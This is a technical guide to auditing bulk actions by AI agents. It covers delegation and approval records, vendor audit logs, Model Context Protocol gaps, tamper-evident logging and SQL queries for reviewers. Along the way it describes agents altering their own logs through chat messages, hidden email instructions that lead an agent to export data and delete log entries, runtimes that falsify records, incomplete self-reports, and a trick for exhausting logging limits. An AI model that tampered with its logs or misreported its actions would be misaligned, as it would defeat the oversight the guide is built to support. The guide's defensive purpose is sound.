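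Both habits seem to be common. The protocol's current roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026), acknowledges that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived tokens. The maintainers' August post, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains that authorisation assumes a person will approve access in a browser. However, more and more callers are agents that act for someone who isn't present or pass narrower authority to sub-agents.

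Each agent should have its own identity and, for each job, a short-lived token. One established way to issue these tokens is token exchange, in which software trades a token for one with fewer rights. WorkOS's *MCP's 2026 roadmap makes enterprise readiness a top priority* (2026) describes it as the way to give a sub-agent less authority than its parent. WorkOS sells login software, but token exchange is an open standard. The new token can name both the person and the agent acting for her, so the receiving system can log both. In the archiving job, crm-worker-7 could get a token that allows only archive_account and expires after an hour.

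### How GitHub, Datadog and Microsoft record agents

According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, the `actor_is_agent` field is true for every event that an agent causes, and a separate `user` field holds the person who initiated it. If the event came from an agent session, `agent_session_id` links it to that session. A session can contain several bulk actions, so the session ID can't replace a job identifier.

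Enterprise owners can find these events from the last 180 days with the filter actor:Copilot, which refers to GitHub's AI assistant. The filter probably won't find an agent that a company built itself and runs with an employee's token.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, also has its own agents. When one of them acts for someone, Datadog records the agent's details in the usr fields and the person's in separate delegator fields, according to *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization*. In GitHub's log, the "user" for an agent's action is a person, so a company that merges the two logs into one user column will mix people with agents.

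Datadog's arrangement also affects searches. An investigator who enters a person's identifier as `@usr.id` gets only what that person did directly. Someone who had an agent delete a hundred dashboards would appear to have done nothing. Datadog's recommended query for a person's full activity therefore covers both fields:

```text
(@usr.id:<USER_ID> OR @delegator.id:<USER_ID>)
```

Even this query finds only actions for which Datadog already records a delegator. Datadog publishes a table of what it covers, condensed here.

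| Source of the action | What Datadog records |
|---|---|
| Bits SRE | Mode and any delegator for most actions, but not for some tool calls and investigations |
| Bits Chat, full page | Interactive mode and the person who asked |
| Bits Chat, inline panel | Neither field yet |
| Bits Security Analyst | Autonomous mode, with no delegator because no person takes part |
| Bits Agent Builder | Neither field yet |
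| Datadog's Model Context Protocol server | A separate marker, is_mcp_call |
| Agents from customers or other companies | Nothing that distinguishes them from ordinary use of keys and tokens |

The same person can ask Bits Chat for the same change twice and leave different records, depending on which window they typed in. A missing delegator can mean that no person took part or that Datadog doesn't yet record one for that action. An investigator needs the coverage table to tell which, and because Datadog is extending its coverage, the table should date from the time of the incident. Any company that runs agents from several vendors would benefit from keeping a similar dated table.

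The mode field records whether an action was interactive, meaning a person was present and gave approval, or autonomous, meaning a system trigger started it. This helps sort events, but the field doesn't record what the person approved.

Microsoft collects audit records for its Copilot assistants and other AI applications in Purview, its compliance product. According to Microsoft, the records include the agent's identifier, name and version. The version matters because an agent can behave differently after a developer changes its instructions.

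Purview also lists each file, email or other resource that Copilot accessed for a request. Each entry can include the kind of access, whether it succeeded, and details of any policy that blocked it, which makes it close to an item record. Microsoft lists read, create and modify as the common kinds of access, but not delete, so an administrator should run a test deletion before relying on these records for bulk deletions.

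Purview's standard auditing includes Microsoft's own Copilots and custom applications built with Copilot Studio. For non-Microsoft applications, the customer has to switch on pay-as-you-go billing, and Purview then keeps the records for 180 days. These applications have their own record types, so a search for CopilotInteraction alone will miss them.

GitHub and Microsoft don't list an approver among these fields. A company that wants to know who approved a bulk action, and on what basis, has to record that itself.

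### Approvals that someone can test later

A log entry that contains only "approved: true" gives an auditor nothing to check. The record has to preserve what the approver agreed to, in a form that software can compare with what the agent then did. The approval in the archiving job could look like this:

```json
{
  "job_id": "job-7f3a",
  "event": "approved",
  "action_type": "archive_account",
  "delegator": "user-118",
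  "agent": "records-agent/3.2",
  "approver": "user-042",
  "shown_to_approver": "audit-store/job-7f3a/preview-screen",
  "approved_count": 4000,
  "approved_set_hash": "41b7...",
  "approved_list": "audit-store/job-7f3a/preview",
  "policy_version": "bulk-actions-12",
  "approved_at": "2026-09-13T15:20:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-09-14T15:20:00Z"
}
```

The shown_to_approver field points to a copy of the screen the manager saw. If it showed only a total and the first twenty names, her approval means less than if she could search the whole list and see which accounts were on hold. The policy version identifies the rules in force that afternoon, including who could approve a job of this size. Without it, an auditor might judge a September approval by rules the company wrote in October.

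An example from the Model Context Protocol shows how what a person sees can differ from what she approves. The July revision adds a new way for a server to ask for confirmation in the middle of a tool call. The post on the release candidate illustrates it with the question "Delete 3 files?" and a yes-or-no answer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The names of the files, a, b and c, are in a separate encoded string that the client sends back with the answer.

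The log needs to include the list of files as well as the question and the answer, or nobody could show later which three files the person approved. Anyone can decode and rewrite a string in this format, so the server should sign it or keep its own copy. Otherwise a faulty or malicious client could attach the same "yes" to a different list. The answer also doesn't identify who gave it, so the client's software has to add the person's identity.

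More tools will probably prompt for confirmation this way. The announcement of the final release (Model Context Protocol, 2026) quotes the head of product at Supabase, a database company, who wants its tools to prompt for confirmation before running a query that would delete data.

In the archiving job, software could have stopped the mistake by comparing approved_set_hash with the target set's hash just before the job started. The approved count could have exposed the mistake, but only to someone who checked it against the actual count. The expiry time would not have helped, because the approval was valid for 24 hours and the job ran about eleven hours after it was given.

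The comparison has to happen outside the agent, because an agent that has already decided to go ahead might skip the check or explain the difference away.

A strict hash check will also stop a job when a single account drops off the list overnight, and staff who see many such stops may ask a developer to remove the check. A better rule is to let the job run if every account in the target set is also on the approved list. If some aren't, the software can ask for a new approval or run the job only on accounts that appear in both. In the archiving job, the second option would have left out at least 180 accounts. The log should record which rule the software applied and which accounts it removed.

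An auditor can compare the approver with the delegator to find people who approved their own requests. When a rule approves a small job automatically, the rule's name belongs in the approver field so that nobody later mistakes the approval for a person's decision. Logging when the preview opened also helps, because an approval two seconds later may be a sign of weak review.

### Instructions and stated reasoning

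The log should keep the delegator's instruction word for word. "Archive the inactive accounts" and "archive accounts with no login for two years" could lead to the same query, but only the second shows that a person, not the agent, chose the two-year limit.

The delegator's message is rarely an agent's only influence. Developers give it standing instructions, and it may read emails, documents and web pages during the task. Surapani and colleagues therefore record who passed authority to whom separately from where information came from. If an email contains a hidden instruction to export the customer list, an agent may follow it with the delegator's full authority. The delegator, agent and credential fields would all look normal, so a reviewer would find the cause only if the log also listed what the agent had read. Purview has a field that marks a resource if Microsoft's software detected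 such an instruction in it.

Audit products differ in how much prompt and response text they keep. GitHub can stream the full text of Copilot requests and responses to a customer's own storage, though the feature is in preview and open only to some enterprise customers. GitHub cuts text that would push a record over 1 megabyte and marks the record as truncated. A record would have room for a list of 4,180 account identifiers but not the full customer records. The documented fields of these records don't include agent_session_id, so an investigator may have to match a prompt to the resulting action by user and time.

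Purview's audit record contains identifiers for the prompts and responses but not their text. According to Microsoft's page on Copilot Studio, a separate Microsoft tool "attempts to retrieve the chat text", which suggests that it won't always succeed. For bulk actions, it's safer to store a copy of the instruction when the job starts.

Many models also write an explanation of what they are about to do and why. It is worth keeping, since one explanation per job takes up very little space and can save a reviewer hours. If the archiving agent had written "I will refresh the list before starting", for example, the reviewer would know at once to compare the list before and after the refresh. The explanation may also reveal a misunderstanding that the query alone doesn't, such as an assumption that archived customers can still log in.

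But the explanation is evidence only of what the model wrote. The model generates it like any other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what led to the tool call. It can sound sensible and still leave out the sentence in an email that changed the model's decision. Some providers also return only a summary of the reasoning, which makes the log an even less direct record of what happened inside the model.

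A field name such as model_stated_reason is better than "reason", because someone who reads the log years later may not know that the model's stated reason can differ from the actual one. No control should depend on this field. If the agent wrote that the manager had approved all 4,180 accounts but the approval record showed 4,000, the reader should trust the approval record.

Instructions and reasoning often contain personal data, and sometimes passwords that a user pasted into the chat. This text belongs in a separate store that fewer people can open, and the job record should contain a pointer to the text and a hash of it. The hash lets an auditor confirm that nobody has changed the text since the job ran.

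### The tracing gap in the Model Context Protocol

Since so many agents make tool calls through the Model Context Protocol, it would be a natural place to standardise these fields, but it doesn't do so yet. Its March 2026 roadmap put audit trails first in a list of problems that companies meet when they use the protocol, and described this area as the least defined of its four priorities. According to WorkOS, the protocol has no standard way to report what a client requested, what the server did and how it ended, so each team builds its own logging.

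The July release made more progress on access than on records. Companies can now use their existing login provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, to decide which agents may connect to which systems. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe calls this a real improvement but argues that the protocol still lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. A central access rule can keep an agent out of the customer database, but it doesn't record which accounts an agent archived once it was let in.

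Several other changes in the release affect anyone who builds an audit trail.

| Change in July 2026 | Consequence for the audit trail |
|---|---|
| No more session identifier | Servers that grouped calls by session need another link, preferably the job identifier |
| Logging feature deprecated | New software should use OpenTelemetry or a local error stream instead |
| Tool name required in the web request's header | A gateway can log which tool an agent called without reading the whole request |
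| New request identifier after a broken connection | One batch can appear twice under different identifiers |
| Standard names for trace context | Different products can link their traces of the same call |

The new request identifiers could cause double counting. If the connection broke during a batch of 20 accounts, the client would have to resend the batch as a new request, and a count of requests would include those accounts twice. Counting idempotency keys instead of requests avoids this.

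Trace context is a set of identifiers that travel with a request so that monitoring tools can follow it from one system to the next. It seems less useful for auditing than the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which hosts the protocol, suggests by calling it "really an audit spine". The proposal behind the change, published by Model Context Protocol, sets the names and formats of three keys for software that sends trace context, as some libraries already did, but doesn't require any software to send it. The keys also have no standard place for a delegator or an approver, and monitoring tools may discard most traces through sampling.

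The baggage key carries extra values along with a request, so it could hold a job identifier. The software around the agent should add the identifier, because a model may copy the wrong one between calls. Baggage should not include names or email addresses, since its values can reach every downstream system. The receiving system should treat the identifier as a label, not as proof of authority, because any sender can set it to any value.

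The next release may improve the identity fields more than the rest of the audit trail. The August roadmap prioritizes agent identity and delegation but, WorkOS notes, no longer includes the audit trails planned in the March roadmap. The maintainers may also work on a way to prove that a person is present, which would help a server distinguish a manager's "yes" from one that software generated. They have set the next release for 30 March 2027 and describe their plans as current thinking, not firm commitments. Companies that run bulk actions before then will have to record the delegator, agent and approver in their own software, at a point that every tool call passes through.

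## Keeping the record complete and protected from change

A company can record a bulk action in three places: at a point that every tool call passes through, in the agent's runtime (the software that runs the model and its tool calls), and in the target system (the customer database in the archiving job).

### Three places to record an action

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
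| Agent's runtime | The instruction, the model's output, retries | Anything it fails to log, and changes that finish after it crashes |
| Gateway between agent and tools | Every call that passes through, the answer, and any refusal | Calls that take another route, and the effects of a command inside the target system |
| Target system | The changes themselves, whichever route they took | The instruction, the approval, and often the agent behind a shared account |

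A gateway is a server that receives, checks and forwards the agent's tool calls. It can log an attempted action before it runs and refuse a job that has grown from 4,000 accounts to 4,180. But if the agent archives all the accounts with one database command, the list of affected accounts has to come from the database.

A gateway also misses calls that go around it, such as when an agent uses an old database password that a developer left in its settings. The network should therefore block every other route. In an experiment with coding agents, Dai, Yang and colleagues (*Hearsay*, 2026) confined each run to a network whose only exit was a logging server, and no outside connection succeeded in 84 runs.

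The target system's log is the best evidence of what happened to each account, but it shows only svc-archive and a new status. A company needs all three records, linked by the job identifier.

Each record also needs enough fields to reconstruct the action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) measures this separately from whether the log includes the action at all. A log that lists a database call without its arguments does well at including the action but badly at making it reconstructable.

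### Why the agent can't keep the authoritative copy

The runtime's log is the easiest to set up, and many products have no other. Dai and colleagues had a language model audit the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the runtime, and a second model from another company also found none. Three frameworks had an append-only log, but the runtime itself wrote it. The other 13 had no such log.

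An agent that can run commands or edit files can often access its own log. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested four popular open-source agents and tampered with the log files of three by sending them chat messages. One of the three was built for security and another ran in a sandbox. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports a related weakness in three command-line agents, all of which loaded a forged transcript entry as a genuine user message when they resumed a session.

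An email with a hidden instruction could make an agent export the customer list and then delete the log entry. According to Surapani and colleagues, NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves.

Runtimes also lose entries without an attack. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, the software rejected the reply without saving either the reply or the rejection. Dai and colleagues found gaps from this or a similar rejection in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The rejected calls never ran, but an audit trail should include attempts. The saved records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they kept a second log outside the agent.

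The agent's closing message is even less complete. It should be shorter than a log, but it can't replace one. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' own reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions. On average, the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions.

The authoritative copy is the one people rely on when records disagree. Neither the agent nor any account or tool it can use should have permission to edit or delete that copy. The gateway and the target system should write it to storage that a different team runs. Only the runtime has the model's full output, so it can send entries there too, but each of those entries should list the runtime as its source.

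### How volume can destroy evidence

A log that nobody can edit still loses evidence if it stops recording. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, records access to messages as MailItemsAccessed. If it generates more than 1,000 of these records in less than 24 hours, it stops writing them for 24 hours, according to a version of Microsoft's *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts* from around 2024. Microsoft's *Investigate compromised email accounts using Purview Audit (Premium)* gives the same limit and specifies that it applies to each mailbox. Microsoft may have changed the limit since, so administrators should check the current documentation before relying on it.

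The limit covers access to individual messages and doesn't affect other actions, such as deletions. Microsoft said that under 1% of mailboxes reach it, but a mailbox that an agent reads in bulk is more likely than most to do so.

Exchange Online also groups all individual accesses within two minutes into one record that lists each message, and it drops repeat accesses to the same message within an hour. One steady session would produce at most 720 records a day, which is under the limit if the limit counts grouped records, as the wording suggests. But the service starts a separate record when the session, network address or folder changes, so if an agent opened a new session for each of 4,180 messages, about 3,180 of them could go unrecorded.

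A property called IsThrottled marks the gap, which would otherwise look like a day without activity. Microsoft advises investigators who find this property to assume that the attacker accessed all the mail in that mailbox over the next 24 hours.

Logs can also be lost on the way to the customer. Contentful's *Near real-time audit logs* describes a newer feed that, unlike the daily export, includes reads. Contentful aims to deliver each event to the customer's own storage within five minutes. If delivery fails, it retries and emails the organisation's owners and administrators. If delivery keeps failing for 24 hours, it permanently discards the undelivered logs. If the storage credentials expire on a Friday evening and nobody reads the email until Monday, Friday night's events will be lost.

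Contentful also warns that a missing event doesn't prove that the request never happened. Some events may arrive twice, so counts should use distinct values of correlation_uid, which identifies the original request.

Bulk actions are the most likely to hit logging limits, because vendors set these limits for the normal pace of work and an agent can make a month's worth of edits in ten minutes. A long list of items can also exceed the maximum size of a single record, which is 256 kilobytes in CloudTrail. An attacker could deliberately trigger a limit by reading a thousand harmless messages in separate sessions before reading the sensitive ones. Before the first real job, a developer should run a harmless test of the same size and count the log entries that arrive.

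### Checks that reveal missing entries

The simplest check is a sequence number. The recorder gives each entry the next number, so if 5,019 follows 5,017, an entry is missing. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions from a separate machine, includes such numbers, and its checking tool reports gaps separately from altered entries. This is useful because a gap may only mean that the disk was full, which wouldn't explain an altered entry.

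Sequence numbers can't reveal that entries are missing from the end of a log, because there is no later number to show the gap. A log that stops also looks the same whether the agent is idle or the recorder is broken. The recorder should therefore write an entry every minute, called a heartbeat, even when nothing happens. Each heartbeat should include the latest sequence number and the number of entries waiting for delivery. If the heartbeats stopped at 02:05, the company couldn't rely on the log for the end of the archiving job, which ran until 02:11.

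Neither check finds an action that never reached the recorder. For that, someone has to reconcile records from separate places. Suppose the agent archived the accounts one call at a time and retried only the 30 accounts that gave no answer, once each. The records might look like this:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Stored target list | 4,180 accounts |
| Runtime's item records | Final outcomes for 4,180 accounts, 30 of them unknown |
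| Gateway's log | 4,210 calls for 4,180 different accounts, with no answer for 30 accounts |
| Database's change log | 3,993 newly archived accounts |

The gateway's count matches the target list after subtracting the 30 retries. The database should show at least the 3,971 confirmed successes and at most 4,001, which is the total if all 30 unknown accounts were archived too. A lower number would mean that the runtime logged successes that never happened or that the database lost entries. A higher number would mean that the database archived accounts that the runtime recorded as failures or that weren't on the list.

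The count of 3,993 is within the range. Comparing the lists shows that the database archived 22 of the 30 unknown accounts and recorded no change to the other 8. Someone should check the current status of those 8 before retrying them, in case a slow request is still waiting. The software should add a new entry for each of the 30 accounts with the finding and leave the original "unknown" in place, because it correctly describes what the company knew when the job ended.

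Comparing counts isn't enough, because they can match by accident. If the database archived one account outside the list and missed one on it, the totals would still agree. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) recommends comparing the records in both directions. Checking the agent's log against the independent record tests whether the logged actions happened, and checking the independent record against the log tests whether any actions are missing from the log.

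Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. An agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The extra email doesn't prove that the agent hid anything, because a person could have used the same account. An auditor would have the same difficulty with svc-archive if several agents shared it.

Disproving a claim about an agent is much easier than proving one. One email sent without approval disproves the claim that a person approved every email, provided the log of approvals is complete. To prove the claim, the company needs an independent record that would have captured any exception.

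### How a log can reveal later changes

Someone could still edit a log before anyone compares it with the others. A hash chain helps to expose such edits. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and the software computes the entry's own hash from its text and that earlier hash:

```text
hash(n) = H( hash(n-1), text(n) )
```

The table shows three entries from the archiving job with short, invented hashes.

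| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved: 4,000 accounts | 0000 | a3f1 |
| 2 | Started: 4,180 accounts | a3f1 | 7c20 |
| 3 | Finished: completed | 7c20 | e95b |

Suppose an employee wants to hide the 180 extra accounts.

1. He changes 4,180 to 4,000 in entry 2. The new text produces the hash 18d4, but the entry still contains 7c20, so a check finds the change.
2. He replaces 7c20 with 18d4 in entry 2. Entry 3 still gives 7c20 as the previous hash, so the check now fails there.
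3. He corrects entry 3 as well, and its own hash becomes 52be. The whole chain now passes.

Only someone who kept the original final hash, e95b, somewhere else can detect the third step. The audit log in *BioFirewall* (2026), a biosecurity screening layer for AI agents, has this weakness, which its description acknowledges. An administrator who controls both the log and the checking tool can rewrite the chain. Adding a secret key to the hash calculation stops people who can write to the log but don't have the key.

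The employee could also delete entry 3, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves. The auditor therefore needs to get both the expected number of entries and the final hash from an independent source.

A Merkle tree lets someone check one entry without seeing the others. The software hashes every entry, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash, the root, remains. If a customer disputes one of the 4,180 item records, the company can give her lawyer that record and 13 hashes. The lawyer can use them to recompute the root and confirm that the record belongs to the job without seeing any other customer's data.

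This works only if the company can't secretly replace the root. External anchoring means giving the root or the final hash to someone outside the company's control, such as a timestamping service or an auditor, or publishing it on a blockchain. If the company hands over e95b at 02:15, anyone can detect a later rewrite. Edits made before 02:15 can't be detected, so more frequent anchoring gives an attacker less time to make them.

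Write-once storage prevents files from being changed or deleted until a set date. It preserves the log itself, which can't be restored from an anchor because an anchor contains only a hash. Some products let privileged administrators lift the lock, so a company should choose a setting that prevents this. The storage should also belong to a separate account with different administrators. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders must still trust the operator if an append-only log is kept within the operator's own systems.

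These methods don't have to prevent a company from deleting personal data. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers hashes of the sensitive text instead of the text, so the company can erase the text and the chain still passes verification.

| Method | What it proves | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | The entries still match the final hash | Rebuilding the chain or cutting off its end, if nobody else has the final hash |
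| Merkle tree | An entry belongs to the set behind a known root | Replacing the root |
| External anchor | The log existed in this form by a certain time | Editing before the anchor, or losing the log |
| Write-once storage | Nobody changed the stored copy while the lock held | Editing before storage, or lifting the lock |

None of these methods proves that an entry was true or that the runtime logged everything. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent's runtime and then made the runtime falsify its own record. The runtime left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in 14 others, and the hash chain passed the check in all 28.

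Zhao and colleagues prove the point about completeness more generally. Suppose an agent archives one extra account and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical to one from a run in which the agent never touched that account. An auditor who reads only the log can't distinguish the two runs, so he can't confirm that the log is complete. Signatures and anchors don't help, because they would be identical too.

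### What researchers have built and measured

Recent audit trail designs for agents mostly combine established methods. *NovaFabric* (2026), for example, seals the record of a whole agent session with a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle tree. It traces the idea of linked hashes to the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and anchoring on a public blockchain. They tampered with an artificial log at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught 90% of edits and deletions because it missed changes to the last entry. Adding Merkle trees raised this to 100%. Only anchoring detected forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of a log and shows each to different people.

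Replaying a hash chain reveals entries missing from the middle of a log, but to find entries missing from the end, an auditor also needs the final hash or the entry count from another source. This qualifies the claim in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has truncated the log.

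Ojewale and colleagues built an open-source Python library that records a model's training, evaluation and deployment, and puts human approvals and waivers in the same chain. It could show who approved the model behind the archiving agent, but its standard events don't cover changes to individual accounts. They call the overhead modest but report no measurements.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the overhead. Per event, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Their abstract presents the 48 microseconds as an addition, but in their results it is the total. The software also needed about 30 milliseconds to prepare an anchor, roughly once per hundred events. For 4,180 accounts, the total would be roughly 1.5 seconds and 2.1 megabytes. The measurements come from artificial workloads and only 38 events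 from real coding sessions, but even ten times the overhead would hardly matter for a bulk job.

The best evidence for keeping a second record comes from Dai and colleagues. They kept a log, outside the runtime's control, of the runtime's traffic with the model and of the processes and file changes on the machine. They then compared this log with the runtime's record in both directions. Using rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In a related test, human readers who had only the runtime's record noticed 37% of alterations. One model flagged 85% of alterations, but also 42% of the unaltered records.

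In a further test, the runtime changed a failed result to a passed one before the result reached the model or the record. The log of model traffic contained the same false result. Only the log of the machine's processes revealed the change, and it did so in all 11 cases. The tasks were short coding jobs, but business software could have the same problem. A faulty tool might return "archived" for an account it never changed, and the gateway would log that answer. The target system's record is therefore worth keeping even when a gateway logs every call.

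### Whether public anchoring is worth it

Public anchoring can be cheap. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring once per 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The 4,180 accounts would need 42 anchors, which would cost about 10 cents on the cheaper network or $290 on Ethereum.

However, they didn't test it against a simpler alternative such as timestamped logs. They consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and think a public blockchain is justified when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on a neutral intermediary.

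So most companies probably don't need public anchoring. They can keep the log in write-once storage under separate administrators and send each day's final hash to their external auditor. The auditor could then detect a later rewrite, and a company that kept two versions would have to explain why one didn't match the hash.

This arrangement won't convince someone who trusts neither the company nor its auditor. If two companies' agents work on the same records and each company blames the other for a deletion, a public anchor gives them a reference that neither controls. They would still need the log itself, because the blockchain holds only hashes. A company should first set up a second, independent record of the agent's actions, since anchoring doesn't reveal actions that were never logged.

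## Querying the audit trail

A protected log is awkward to search, because the entries about one job are scattered among thousands of others. Reviewers should search a copy in an ordinary database and leave the original in write-once storage. If the two differ, the original takes precedence, and a developer can rebuild the copy from it.

### The two tables

Most questions need only two tables: `jobs`, with one row per job, and `items`, with one row per attempt on an item. The SQL here is for PostgreSQL.

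```sql
CREATE TABLE jobs (
  job_id         text PRIMARY KEY,
  action_type    text NOT NULL,
  is_bulk        boolean,
  delegator      text,
  approver       text,
  approved_count integer,
  planned_count  integer,
  system_status  text,
  started_at     timestamptz,
  finished_at    timestamptz
);

CREATE TABLE items (
  record_id      text PRIMARY KEY,
  job_id         text,
  session_id     text,
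  credential     text,
  action_type    text NOT NULL,
  item_id        text,
  attempt        integer NOT NULL DEFAULT 1,
  outcome        text,
  previous_value text,
  new_value      text,
  event_time     timestamptz,
  received_at    timestamptz
);
```

The loading software fills in a job's row as its entries arrive, so a job that has started but not finished has no `finished_at`. `planned_count` is the size of the target set, and `is_bulk` is set using the thresholds in the catalogue of action types. In `items`, `job_id` stays empty if a call arrived without a job identifier. The table has two time columns because a record can reach the database long after the event.

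Several queries need only the last attempt on each item. A view, which is a saved query that behaves like a table, can supply it:

```sql
CREATE VIEW final_items AS
SELECT DISTINCT ON (job_id, item_id) *
FROM items
WHERE job_id IS NOT NULL
ORDER BY job_id, item_id, attempt DESC;
```

Later findings, such as the discovery that 22 unknown accounts had changed, belong in a separate table so that the totals in this view still match the job record.

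### Questions about whole jobs

This query lists all bulk actions that started on 14 September:

```sql
SELECT job_id, action_type, delegator, planned_count, system_status
FROM jobs
WHERE is_bulk
  AND started_at >= '2026-09-14 00:00+00'
  AND started_at <  '2026-09-15 00:00+00'
ORDER BY started_at;
```

| job_id | action_type | delegator | planned_count | system_status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| job-7f3a | archive_account | user-118 | 4180 | completed |
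| job-80d4 | export_contact | user-205 | 1200 | |

"Completed" is only the receiving system's word for the archiving job, and the export below it has no status at all.

A second query finds jobs like that export, which started but have no final record:

```sql
SELECT job_id, action_type, started_at
FROM jobs
WHERE finished_at IS NULL
  AND started_at < now() - interval '2 hours';
```

| job_id | action_type | started_at |
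|---|---|---|
| job-80d4 | export_contact | 2026-09-14 06:40+00 |

The export may still be running, it may have crashed, or its last log entry may have been lost. The two-hour window should cover a job's normal run time plus the usual delay before records arrive.

The next query puts the approved, planned, attempted and changed counts side by side:

```sql
SELECT j.job_id, j.approved_count, j.planned_count,
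       count(f.item_id) AS attempted,
       count(*) FILTER (WHERE f.outcome = 'succeeded') AS changed
FROM jobs j
LEFT JOIN final_items f ON f.job_id = j.job_id
WHERE j.job_id = 'job-7f3a'
GROUP BY j.job_id;
```

| job_id | approved_count | planned_count | attempted | changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| job-7f3a | 4000 | 4180 | 4180 | 3971 |

The jump from the first number to the second shows that the job grew after the manager approved it. If "attempted" were lower than "planned", the missing items would count as unknown.

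A daily report could use the same idea to find every job that exceeded its approval, with the condition `planned_count > coalesce(approved_count, 0)`. The `coalesce` is needed because `approved_count` is null if nobody approved the job. Without it, SQL would treat the comparison as neither true nor false and leave the job out of the report.

### Loops that amount to a bulk action

A loop of single calls may have no job record, or it may consist of many small jobs. This query ignores jobs and counts the items each session attempted with the same action type within any 60 minutes. If a record has no session identifier, the query groups it by credential.

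```sql
SELECT source, action_type, max(items_in_hour) AS peak
FROM (
  SELECT coalesce(session_id, credential) AS source,
         action_type,
         count(*) OVER (
           PARTITION BY coalesce(session_id, credential), action_type
           ORDER BY event_time
           RANGE BETWEEN interval '1 hour' PRECEDING AND CURRENT ROW
         ) AS items_in_hour
  FROM items
  WHERE attempt = 1
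    AND event_time >= '2026-09-13 23:00+00'
    AND event_time <  '2026-09-15 00:00+00'
) AS counts
GROUP BY source, action_type
HAVING max(items_in_hour) >= 100;
```

| source | action_type | peak |
|---|---|---|
| session-51 | archive_account | 4180 |

One session tried to archive 4,180 accounts within an hour, whatever the individual calls looked like.

The moving window catches bursts of activity that a simpler query, grouping records by clock hour, would miss. If an agent archived 60 accounts just before two o'clock and 60 just after, it would stay under the limit of 100 in both clock hours, but the moving window would count all 120. The search starts an hour early so it also catches a loop that runs past midnight.

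The query would still miss an agent that opens a new session for every item, so it is worth running again with `credential` in place of the session. This produces more false alarms when several programs share an account such as svc-archive. The limit of 100 suits archiving, but the catalogue's limit for role changes is 5.

### Questions about items

To find items outside the approved list, a reviewer first loads the stored list into a table called `approved_list`.

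```sql
SELECT f.outcome, count(*) AS accounts
FROM final_items f
WHERE f.job_id = 'job-7f3a'
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM approved_list a
    WHERE a.job_id = f.job_id AND a.item_id = f.item_id
  )
GROUP BY f.outcome;
```

| outcome | accounts |
|---|---|
| succeeded | 171 |
| denied | 4 |
| error | 2 |
| skipped | 2 |
| unknown | 1 |

The agent archived at least 171 accounts that the manager never approved. The rows add up to exactly 180, so none of the 4,000 accounts in the preview had dropped out.

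This query uses `NOT EXISTS` because `NOT IN`, which many people would use, returns nothing if the approved list contains a single blank identifier, perhaps from an empty line at the end of the file. The job would then look clean.

Anyone who has to undo the job needs each account's earlier value:

```sql
SELECT f.item_id, i.previous_value, f.outcome
FROM final_items f
LEFT JOIN items i
  ON i.job_id = f.job_id AND i.item_id = f.item_id AND i.attempt = 1
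WHERE f.job_id = 'job-7f3a'
  AND f.outcome IN ('succeeded', 'unknown');
```

| item_id | previous_value | outcome |
|---|---|---|
| acct-20931 | on_hold | succeeded |
| acct-31877 | active | unknown |

These are two of 4,001 rows. Someone has to look up the current status of the 30 unknown accounts before changing them back. With only a list of successes, 22 customers would have stayed locked out.

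The query takes the previous value from the first attempt because the second attempt may have read "archived" as the previous value, if the first archived the account but the response never arrived. Restoring that value would do nothing. Before restoring any account, the software should also check that nobody has changed it since the job ran.

### Questions about people and credentials

A search for everything done by or for one person has to include both the actions taken under her own login and those she delegated, as Datadog's two-field query does.

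```sql
SELECT CASE WHEN j.delegator = 'user-118'
            THEN 'through an agent' ELSE 'own login' END AS route,
       i.action_type,
       count(DISTINCT i.item_id) AS items
FROM items i
LEFT JOIN jobs j ON j.job_id = i.job_id
WHERE (i.credential = 'user-118' OR j.delegator = 'user-118')
  AND i.event_time >= '2026-09-01 00:00+00'
  AND i.event_time <  '2026-10-01 00:00+00'
GROUP BY route, i.action_type;
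```

| route | action_type | items |
|---|---|---|
| through an agent | archive_account | 4180 |
| own login | update_account | 12 |

Almost every action recorded under the analyst's name that month came from one instruction to an agent. The same search for the manager, user-042, would not return the archiving job, because she only approved it. A reviewer looking for approvals also needs to search the `approver` column.

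The last query looks for a refused action that later succeeded on the same item with another credential:

```sql
SELECT d.item_id,
       d.credential AS refused,
       s.credential AS accepted,
       s.event_time - d.event_time AS delay
FROM items d
JOIN items s
  ON  s.item_id = d.item_id
  AND s.action_type = d.action_type
  AND s.credential <> d.credential
  AND s.event_time > d.event_time
  AND s.event_time <= d.event_time + interval '24 hours'
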